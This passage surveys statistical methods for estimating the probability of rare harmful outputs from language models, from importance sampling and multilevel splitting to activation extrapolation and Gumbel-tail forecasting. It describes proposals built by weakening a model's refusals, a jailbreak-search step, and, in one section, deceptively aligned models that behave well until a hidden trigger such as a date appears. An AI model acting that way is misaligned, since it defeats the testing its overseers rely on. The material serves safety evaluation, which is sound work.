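The main problem with sampling from a base model is that it may not write like an assistant. It may not answer a question at all, and even when it does, it may give low probability to an assistant's usual phrases. Angell and colleagues' method and Logit Path Extrapolation both start from a post-trained model and weaken its refusals, so the model still writes like an assistant. If the style mismatch adds 0.1 nats per token to the KL divergence, then by the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, it multiplies the number of draws needed by e^10, or about 22,000, for a 100-token answer, and by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, for a 500-token answer. Letting the base model write only the first few tokens, or giving it the opening of a chat to continue, should reduce the mismatch.

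Base models would also be poor proposals for harm that post-training introduced, since they may almost never produce it. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* is meant to find such rare behavior with far fewer samples. It measures how post-training changed the model's logits and adds a multiple of that change to the post-trained logits, which exaggerates the effects of post-training. Estimating a probability from the resulting samples would still require reweighting them.

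### Reaching a rare event in steps

Other methods use multilevel splitting, which breaks the rare event into stages that are each common enough to observe easily. If one output in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for five stages, the final probability is 0.00001. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies multilevel splitting to events of increasing severity, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it to a model's activations.

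In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) resample partly written answers. The model under test generates every token. At set points, the algorithm pauses, groups similar partial answers, and copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number. The resulting answers in each group share the group's weight, so its total stays the same.

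For example, suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and 98 of them look like refusals. After regrouping, 50 of the 100 places go to refusals, with a combined weight of 0.98, and 50 go to copies of the other two answers, with a combined weight of 0.02. Each of those copies therefore weighs 0.0004. If the only harmful outputs come from five of these copies, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased with any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it noisy. Their best versions group partial answers by the model's internal activations early on and by the judge's score later.

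One test of the method used toxic stories from a small model, TinyStories-33M. For one prompt, ordinary sampling of about a million outputs gave an estimated toxicity probability of 0.0000124. The best weighted ensembles used 14,336 outputs per run, and their estimates, averaged over 40 runs, came within 5% of this value. That figure overstates the method's demonstrated accuracy, because the reference value rests on about 13 toxic stories and could easily be off by a quarter. Individual runs also varied by more than the estimate itself. The method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping by the judge's score alone made it worse than plain sampling.

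It still compared well on that prompt with the method of Angell and colleagues and the method in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns functions that guide partial answers toward the target. Both of those methods varied more between runs than plain sampling would have with the same budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble was again the most accurate of the three methods in the three categories of harmful request shown in the main results. But the reference probabilities there were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to measure.

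Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the outputs have been sampled. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off and reused the outputs they already had. The lower cut-off raised the reference probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029. The two other methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of toxicity. The weighted ensembles that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference.

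*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an algorithm that repeatedly edits complete answers. It cuts an answer at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favors high scores on the property of interest. The answers form a Markov chain, since each depends only on the one before. The algorithm repeats this with increasingly strong preferences for high scores, then combines all the samples and reweights them to recover the original distribution.

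Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, by estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens, the chains reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling did with a similar number. Doubling the chains' length changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust those only to the right order of magnitude. Many of the hardest texts were the same syllable repeated dozens of times, which the model gave a high probability even though no person would write it.

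Readability suits this method because it changes gradually, so the chain can improve an answer in small steps. A judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts provides no guidance until the chain happens on a harmful answer. Dorman and colleagues recommend building a smooth substitute score in such cases, though even that may not be enough. Yang and colleagues ran the method with a smooth score on five events in which GPT-2 Small produces a particular token. It estimated the two most common events reasonably well but never found the token for the other three, whose probabilities ranged from about 0.0000018 down to 0.000000014. They used the same preference strengths for every event, without tuning, so a better schedule might find rarer events.

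### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues' own method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to be the proposal. Angell and colleagues need some harmful outputs to choose their settings, but when harm is rare enough, finding them is the original problem. Iterative unalignment instead uses a smooth training signal that tends to rise as the event gets more likely. For example, a signal for estimating how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data could reward any attempt to delete data. The signal can reward some harmless cases too, because the judge removes them later. Leaving out some kinds of harm is worse, since the proposal may then learn to avoid them.

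Training on this signal alone would make the copy repeat whichever way of producing the event it found first, like the lopsided proposal. The algorithm therefore penalizes the copy for departing from the original model's token probabilities. It strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven and weakens it when they are stable. After training, the copy is used as the proposal to generate new outputs for ordinary importance sampling.

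Yang and colleagues tested the method on events whose true probabilities they could calculate precisely, mostly whether a given token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens. For events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, the method used over 800 times less computing time than plain sampling on average, including training. With 50-token outputs, it needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The method's estimates were all within a factor of 1.6 of the true probability on the five events used to test Dorman and colleagues' method, including the three where Dorman and colleagues' method never found the token.

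This is the strongest evidence that any of these methods works for probabilities far below 0.0001. But a single token is much simpler than a harmful answer, and the gains shrank as events became more complex. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest saving in computing time was 11-fold. Estimates may also be less accurate for larger models, since errors were bigger on Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion parameters, than on GPT-2 Small.

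### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a steered copy | Weights and activations | Some harmful examples to choose the settings, then hundreds of outputs per query |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of the model and of a less safe variant | Up to 100 outputs at each of several blends, for every query |
| Weighted ensemble | Ability to continue partial answers; activations for the best results | About 1,000 outputs per query on Llama-3.1-8B, plus grouping at each pause |
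| Markov chain sampling | Outputs only, if the model can continue a partial answer | A smooth score, and about 400 million tokens per property in the main test |
| Iterative unalignment | Weights, with the ability to train them | A training signal and 38,400 training outputs per single-token event |

The savings reported for these methods are not directly comparable. The number of samples that plain sampling needs grows in proportion to the event's rarity, so any method that copes with rarity shows a larger saving on rarer events. The 800-fold saving from iterative unalignment was measured on events at least a thousand times rarer than those on which Angell and colleagues reported a 10- to 20-fold saving. On an event with a probability of about 0.0001, in which three words had to appear in a set order, iterative unalignment took more than twice as much computing time as plain sampling, because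 training the proposal took more time than it saved.

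## Can a rare failure be estimated from activations, without finding an example of it?

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a failure without an example of it. It fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of that distribution lies where the failure would occur. The methods in the previous section need harmful outputs to reweight or fit, so they can't be used if neither the model nor a steered or less safe copy ever produces one.

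### A test problem with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with searching for examples. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that develops theory for making AI systems safe. They asked how likely a random input is to make a given token the model's top choice:

P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

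Here D is a distribution of inputs, t is the target token, and M(x) is the token with the highest logit. Because decoding is greedy, each query's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and the goal is to estimate the share of queries drawn from D for which it is 1. This is a tail of the query distribution, whereas the importance sampling described earlier measured the tail of a single query's outputs.

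The three models were very small base models, with one, two and four layers, trained only to predict web text and code. The eight input distributions included random hexadecimal characters, random English words, and Python tokens ending in a colon. In all eight, each token is independent of the others. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

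Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 (2^16) runs of the model. In that many ordinary samples, a token with a probability of 10^−5 has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of 10^−8 has less than a 0.1% chance.

### Two methods that search for inputs

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) apply importance sampling to inputs instead of outputs. They replace the original input distribution, p(x), with a distribution, q(x), that makes the target token more likely.

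ITGIS changes the odds at each position separately. For every token that could stand at position i, it calculates a score, which is roughly how much that token would raise the target's logit on average. The estimate comes from the model's gradients and treats the effect as linear. ITGIS then sets

qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) × exp(score / T),

where the temperature T controls how much the scores matter. With T = 1, a token with a score of 2 becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to one with a score of 0. The scores are themselves averages over inputs drawn from q, so the algorithm has to adjust the two together.

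ITGIS can't favor particular combinations of tokens. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two input tokens match. If the input is random hexadecimal characters, every character has the same average score at either position, so the scores don't favor matching pairs.

MHIS scores the whole input instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(target's logit on x / T).

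Sampling from this distribution directly would require computing the target's logit for every possible input, so MHIS takes a random walk through inputs instead. At each step, it picks a position at random and uses the gradient to propose a new token there, favoring tokens that should raise the target's logit. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk, in the long run, visit inputs in proportion to their probability under q. The proposal step comes from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

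### Two methods that extrapolate

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. For each sampled input, it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap is zero or less. If the gaps average 12 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations below the mean, so the estimate is about one in a billion. Small errors in the fit can greatly change an estimate this far into the tail. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the estimate would be 25 times higher.

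Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations from which the model computes its logits, a vector of 512 numbers in these models. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vector for each.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means transforming them so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the target token win, and call its direction d.
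4. Split each recorded vector into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b.
5. Pair every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and calculate the share of pairs whose sum makes the target win.

The last step turns n real vectors into n² synthetic ones. With n = 65,536, that makes about 4.3 billion, the same as the number of real inputs used to calculate the true probabilities. Because every a lies on the same line, the program can avoid checking the synthetic vectors one at a time. It can sort the a's once, find the stretch of the line where the target wins for each b, and count the a's in that stretch.

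For example, suppose the target wins only if a and b both take unusual values, and each does so once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 recorded vectors, about 6.6 have the right a and about 6.6 have the right b, but probably none has both. Pairing every recorded a with every recorded b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 win, so the estimated probability is about 10^−8.

This estimate is correct only if a and b are independent. The true probability could range from zero, if the right values never occurred together, to 10^−4, if they always did. Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. For example, if a is symmetric around zero and one coordinate of b depends only on a², that coordinate is uncorrelated with a even though a determines it exactly.

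QLD also works best when a and b contribute about equally to the result, which influenced the choice of d. If b barely affected the result, the n² combinations would contain little more information than the original n vectors.

### Search won the first comparison

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

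A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring, choosing a, b and c to fit the true probabilities.

After this adjustment, both search methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD barely beat guessing one well-chosen constant for every token, which is about how well plain sampling would do after the same adjustment. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens.

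The adjustment makes the result hard to apply in practice, because a developer estimating an unknown probability has no true values to fit the constants to. The constant b also considerably helps a search that finds nothing, because it replaces the search's estimate of zero with a typical value for tokens of that kind.

### Why a search can fail

ARC remained more interested in extrapolation, because in some cases no practical search can find a failure. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. The only publicly known practical way to find an input with a chosen output is to keep trying inputs. Suppose a model computed SHA-256 and failed whenever the first 40 bits were all zero. A search would need about a trillion attempts to find one failure. But a few thousand samples would show that each bit is zero about half the time and that the bits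 appear unrelated. Multiplying the 40 probabilities gives an estimated failure rate of 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

That estimate assumes the model has no hidden exceptions. If its developer had also made it fail on a secret phrase that occurs in one input in a billion, the samples would almost certainly look the same, and the estimate would be about a thousand times too low. A method that never encounters the phrase would have to find the exception in the model's weights.

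### Splitting the event in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without adjusting the estimates. They also added a method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies multilevel splitting to activations. It scores an activation vector by the target token's margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. When the margin is above zero, the target has the highest logit.

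1. Record activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs, whiten them, and model each coordinate with a heavy-tailed distribution (a Student-t).
2. Take 2,000 of the recorded vectors and set a threshold at the 60th percentile of their margins.
3. Discard the vectors below the threshold and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps that tend toward typical activations, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
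5. Set a new, higher threshold and repeat until it reaches zero.

About 40% of the vectors survive each round, and the estimate is the product of the survival rates, so reaching a probability of 10^−9 takes about 23 rounds. Without the random steps, the 2,000 vectors would soon be copies of the few best originals, and no margin could exceed the best one already recorded.

The algorithm never needs an input that triggers the target token, because it moves through activations rather than text. But some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond to any possible input. The fitted distribution also still treats the whitened coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu present this approach as an improvement on QLD because the assumption is explicit and can be replaced with a better one.

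The accuracy of the estimates can depend heavily on the choice of distribution. In a small test with 12 tokens on hexadecimal inputs, a normal distribution made 92% of the estimates at least a thousand times too low. The Student-t distribution used in the main experiments reduced that share to 8%, and a version that let extreme values occur together in several coordinates reduced it to zero. Estimates on random English words and Python tokens were much less sensitive to the choice.

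### The cost of guessing too low

To score estimates of zero without adjusting them, Parulekar and Liu introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from q to p.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every probability t between q and p, giving more weight to t near zero. The small constant ε keeps that weight finite when the estimate is zero. The average over tokens includes another factor so that a tenfold error counts about equally whether the true probability is 10^−5 or 10^−9.

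The exponent α controls how heavily the loss penalizes guessing too low relative to guessing too high. If ε is negligible, guesses ten times too low and ten times too high have the same loss at α = 1.5. At α = 2, where the formula reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss, the low guess has 4.8 times the loss of the high one, and at α = 3 it has 100 times the loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods in general and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

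The table gives the average SPB loss over the eight input distributions. Lower is better, but losses can only be compared between methods with the same α.

| Model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
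| 4 layers, α = 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The search methods, which ranked first in the original comparison, now rank last because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. The size of their disadvantage depends on ε, which sets the penalty for a zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code that had made QLD's results worse, so removing the adjustment isn't the only reason the order changed.

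GA-AMLS does about as well as QLD or better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, but QLD does better when underestimates are penalized more. QLD avoids the heaviest penalties because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the true values on average, but a few are far too low. At α = 2, the hexadecimal inputs account for about 90% of each method's total loss on the two-layer model.

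For a safety test, underestimating is usually the more dangerous mistake, since it can make a model look ready to release when it isn't. That favors QLD, which is also 300 to 400 times faster than GA-AMLS. But a method that always overestimates isn't much use for comparing two models, because the size of the overestimate may differ between them.

Either method gave nearly the same estimate each time it was run on the same token, so rerunning it would not reveal its errors. Across tokens, the standard deviation of GA-AMLS's error ranged from a factor of about 5 in the best setting to more than 1,000 in the worst. QLD's ranged from a factor of about 4 to about 60.

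The benchmark's true probabilities are estimated from 2^32 samples, so they are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10^−9 should appear only about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer led on every model at α = 1.5. Its advantage was in the rarer events, and QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models among tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times.

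### Catching failures that a model hides

ARC is mainly interested in a more serious kind of failure, deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well when it detects signs of training and behaves differently once it detects that it has been deployed. Jacob Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* uses the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers often rely on adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. The search may never produce the trigger, and ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case where adversarial training might fail.

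ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the model. *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies each output as catastrophic or not. Suppose that analyzing the detector shows it flags an output only when three conditions all hold, and analyzing the model shows that the conditions are independent. If each condition has a probability of one in a million, roughly three million samples are enough to estimate all three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10^−18. Estimating that probability by waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10^18 samples.

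Real networks would have far more complicated structure than this. ARC expects the analysis to be a formal description that could be as large as the network. An algorithm would read it, even if no person could understand it. Another algorithm would build it during training, which ARC thinks might roughly double the cost of training.

Developers could then train the model to make the estimate smaller. With importance sampling, this would be much the same as adversarial training, since the estimate depends on failures that the search has found. With extrapolation, training could lower the estimated risk even if nobody had ever seen a failure. To cover unknown triggers, ARC suggests using an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small.

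### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* argues that this plan is unlikely to work. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC working on its theoretical research.

One objection is that the failure rate depends on how people write prompts, so no analysis of the model alone can be sure to find it. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each of these properties appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

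According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, that correlation should be somewhere in its weights. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but points out that a model may have no information about how often it will misbehave by accident. The reply works better for a model that is deliberately waiting for a signal, because its plan involves some expectation of seeing that signal. But then the task is to extract a belief that the model is hiding, a problem ARC had worked on before it turned to rare events and that remained unsolved.

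Broad input distributions have a different problem, which is that they can give the trigger for a failure almost no probability. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, described a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody building a test distribution knows what they are. The distribution would give the correct factors such a small probability that even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to influence training. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledges this problem and has not proposed a solution. Training against an imperfect estimate could also teach the model to exploit the estimator's errors without becoming any safer.

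Matolcsi's biggest doubt is whether useful estimates are possible. He asks how likely ChatGPT is, when prompted with ten random dictionary words, to write a response of at least 100 words that ends in a particular threat. He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because a story could reach that ending in so many ways. He also calls Wu and Hilton's paper a negative result for ARC's approach, because QLD did worse than importance sampling.

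Parulekar and Liu's experiments weaken that last point. With the corrected code and no adjustment to the estimates, QLD did better than both search methods on all three models. But the targets in these experiments were still single tokens, so the results don't help much with the question about ChatGPT.

### Better estimates for untrained networks

ARC has since had clearer success with simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic neural networks without the attention layers that language models use. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer's activations from that of the previous layer, without running the network on any input. It describes these distributions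 by their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's output would exceed a high threshold. The method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary samples. Its relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million, which are a hundred times too rare to expect even one in that many samples. It remained better than all the alternatives until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that. In practice it often takes longer to run than sampling, although according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers had made no serious attempt to optimize its speed.

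These networks were untrained, with random weights. The method works because their activations stay close to a normal distribution, so a few low-order statistics describe them well. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the much harder step of updating the estimate as the network trains still to be done.

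That step is difficult even for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, one of which has only 432 parameters. ARC would consider even matching the accuracy of random sampling "a major research breakthrough" for most of the larger models, including that one. ARC has reported partial progress on a network with one hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained.

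### From single tokens to harmful answers

Predicting one token is very different from predicting harmful conduct. ARC points out that developers could block a single dangerous token with a filter. A harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long and can be worded in many ways, and an agent's actions also depend on how the outside world responds.

A judge model can reduce a long answer to a single token. In ARC's example, a second model checks whether code contains bugs, and the rare event is that it outputs "yes." In principle, QLD could use the judge's activations instead of the original model's, with one vector for each answer judged. Nobody has shown that QLD's independence assumption would hold in this case, and the estimate would include the judge's mistakes.

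Using realistic queries instead of random tokens would be another change. ITGIS assumes that input tokens are independent, and MHIS uses this independence to run efficiently. QLD and GLD need only a sample of inputs, so they could use real queries without modification. But real queries fall into topics and styles, which probably makes different parts of the activations more dependent on each other than they are with random tokens. QLD would then combine the a of a cooking question with the b of a chemistry question, and some of these synthetic vectors might be unlike any activation the model produces.

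The models would also be much larger. Llama-3.1-8B, which Angell and colleagues tested with importance sampling, has 32 layers, while the models here have at most four. Parulekar and Liu say it is unknown whether their findings about bias and heavy-tailed activations hold at that scale. Both comparisons used only base models, so they don't show whether an extrapolated estimate would still rank models or queries correctly after post-training.

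## How can a small test forecast the worst query of a much larger one?

Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries and finds that the highest is 0.001. If the deployed model then receives a million queries from the same source, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will have a higher elicitation probability. How much higher depends on queries too rare to show up in the test. Extreme-value extrapolation estimates the increase by fitting a curve to the highest values in the test and extending it to rarer queries.

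### Three shapes for the maximum

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. If a single value is at most x with probability F(x), then n independent values are all at most x with probability F(x)^n. The maximum usually drifts upward as n grows, so statisticians shift and rescale it to keep it in a fixed range. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges as n grows, the limit can have only three shapes, apart from the trivial case of a single point. This result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem.

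The limiting distribution can belong to so few families because the maximum of 10n values is also the highest of ten separate maxima of n values each. For large n, the distributions of all these maxima have nearly the same shape. The highest of ten draws from the limiting distribution must therefore have that same shape, apart from a shift or a change of scale. Only three families of distributions have this property.

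| Shape | Probability that the maximum is at most x | Effect of taking the highest of m draws | Typical origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | Shifts by log m | Tails that fall faster than any power law, such as the exponential and the normal |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)), for x > 0 | Stretches by m^(1/α) | Tails that fall like a power of x |
| Reversed Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α), for x < 0 | Shrinks toward the upper limit by m^(1/α) | Many distributions with a fixed upper limit, such as the uniform |

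*The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) explains which tails lead to which shape, though some distributions lead to none of the three. *Posted Pricing and Competition in Large Markets* (2025) mentions an example based on the function e^(−x − sin x). If that is the probability of exceeding x, its logarithm keeps oscillating around a straight line however large x gets, so the distribution of the maximum never settles into one of the three shapes.

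The Gumbel shape is convenient for forecasting because its tail becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Let S(x) be the share of values above x, known as the survival function. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

When x is large, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β,

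which is linear in x. Each tenfold increase in rarity therefore raises x by the same amount.

A distribution's maxima can approach the Gumbel shape even if its tail isn't straight, as with the normal distribution. A line through the normal distribution's one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values puts its one-in-a-million value 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the true figure is 4.75. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) lists the normal and lognormal distributions among those that break the straight-line assumption. The theorem makes a straight line a reasonable guess, but only experiments can show whether the tail is straight for language models over the range that matters.

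### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a straight line fitted to them directly would eventually give impossible values. The score has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.22 for a probability of 0.0001, −1.93 for 0.001, 0.37 for 0.5 and 4.60 for 0.99.

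They expect a Gumbel tail in this score by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. That loss is a negative log-probability. Searching through more queries for the worst one resembles further optimization, so −log p for the worst query might fall in the same way. The analogy is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the tail is Gumbel.

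The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of m test queries and convert them to scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries lies above the i-th highest.
3. Fit a line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

Jones and colleagues don't state the formula i/(m + 1), but Schwarzer and Niekum found that it matches the points in one of their graphs.

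Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition, the survival function at Q(n) is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b.

Since log(1/n) = −log n, solving for Q(n) gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Schwarzer and Niekum give the same formula. The original paper has log n − b in place of log n + b, apparently a misprint. To turn the score back into a probability, we use −log p = e^(−ψ), which gives

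−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, −log p shrinks as a power of n. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by 10^(1/a).

### A forecast from two points

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. At these thresholds, −log p is 9.21 and 6.91, so it shrinks by a quarter when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the trend continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks −log p by a quarter of its current value.

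| Number of queries | −log p | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.054 |

The forecast for a million queries is 0.054, over 50 times the highest probability in the test. Extrapolating the probability itself, which rose tenfold in the first step, would have given a forecast of 1.

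In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4, so the sign of b is easy to check. The line should pass through a probability of 0.0001 at 100 queries, but the misprinted formula gives 0.97.

The example also shows how sensitive the forecast is to the test data. The forecast for a million queries would be 0.014 if the measured value at 1,000 queries were 0.0005, and 0.15 if it were 0.002. The highest score among 1,000 random queries can easily vary fourfold like this from one test to the next, which changes the forecast roughly tenfold.

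### Tests on requests for dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to get the information from another model. The researchers removed any query that contained the key word of the answer.

Sampling enough outputs for this many queries would have taken a great deal of compute, so most of the experiments used substitutes that need only one run of the model per query. One was the probability of a single fixed sentence containing the harmful fact, and another was the probability of that sentence's key word, given the query and the words before it. Both can miss harm. For example, a model that gives the same instructions in different words has a low probability of producing the fixed sentence.

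To test the forecasts, the researchers split the queries into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They fitted the line to each evaluation set and compared the forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

The Gumbel-tail method was compared with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set and calculates the expected maximum. The log-normal forecast therefore predicts the extremes mostly from typical queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the most dangerous ones.

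The Gumbel-tail method had an average log error of 1.7, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal method. These errors are in powers of ten, so they correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over all evaluation sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 50-fold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These large errors involved very small numbers, since the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny. The average absolute error was below 0.02 for both methods.

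Larger evaluation sets helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal method. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average log error from 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal error hardly changed, from 2.4 to 2.3. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top 10% of the queries, which may not behave like a tail, whereas the ten highest of 1,000 are the top 1%. The log-normal method only gets a more precise mean and standard deviation from the extra data, which doesn't help if a normal distribution has the wrong tail.

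### Frequencies and totals

The same line also gives a forecast of behavior frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. If the line reaches the threshold at n queries, the forecast frequency is 1/n. In the worked example, the line reaches a probability of 0.1 at about 6.6 million queries, so the forecast is that about one query in 6.6 million exceeds 0.1.

Jones and colleagues tested this on the key-word probabilities, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, in cases where fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold. For aggregate risk, the probability of at least one harmful output, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. They drew most elicitation probabilities from the evaluation set and only the rarest from the fitted line. The table gives the average log errors, including those from the tests on misaligned actions described below.

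| What the forecast predicts | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

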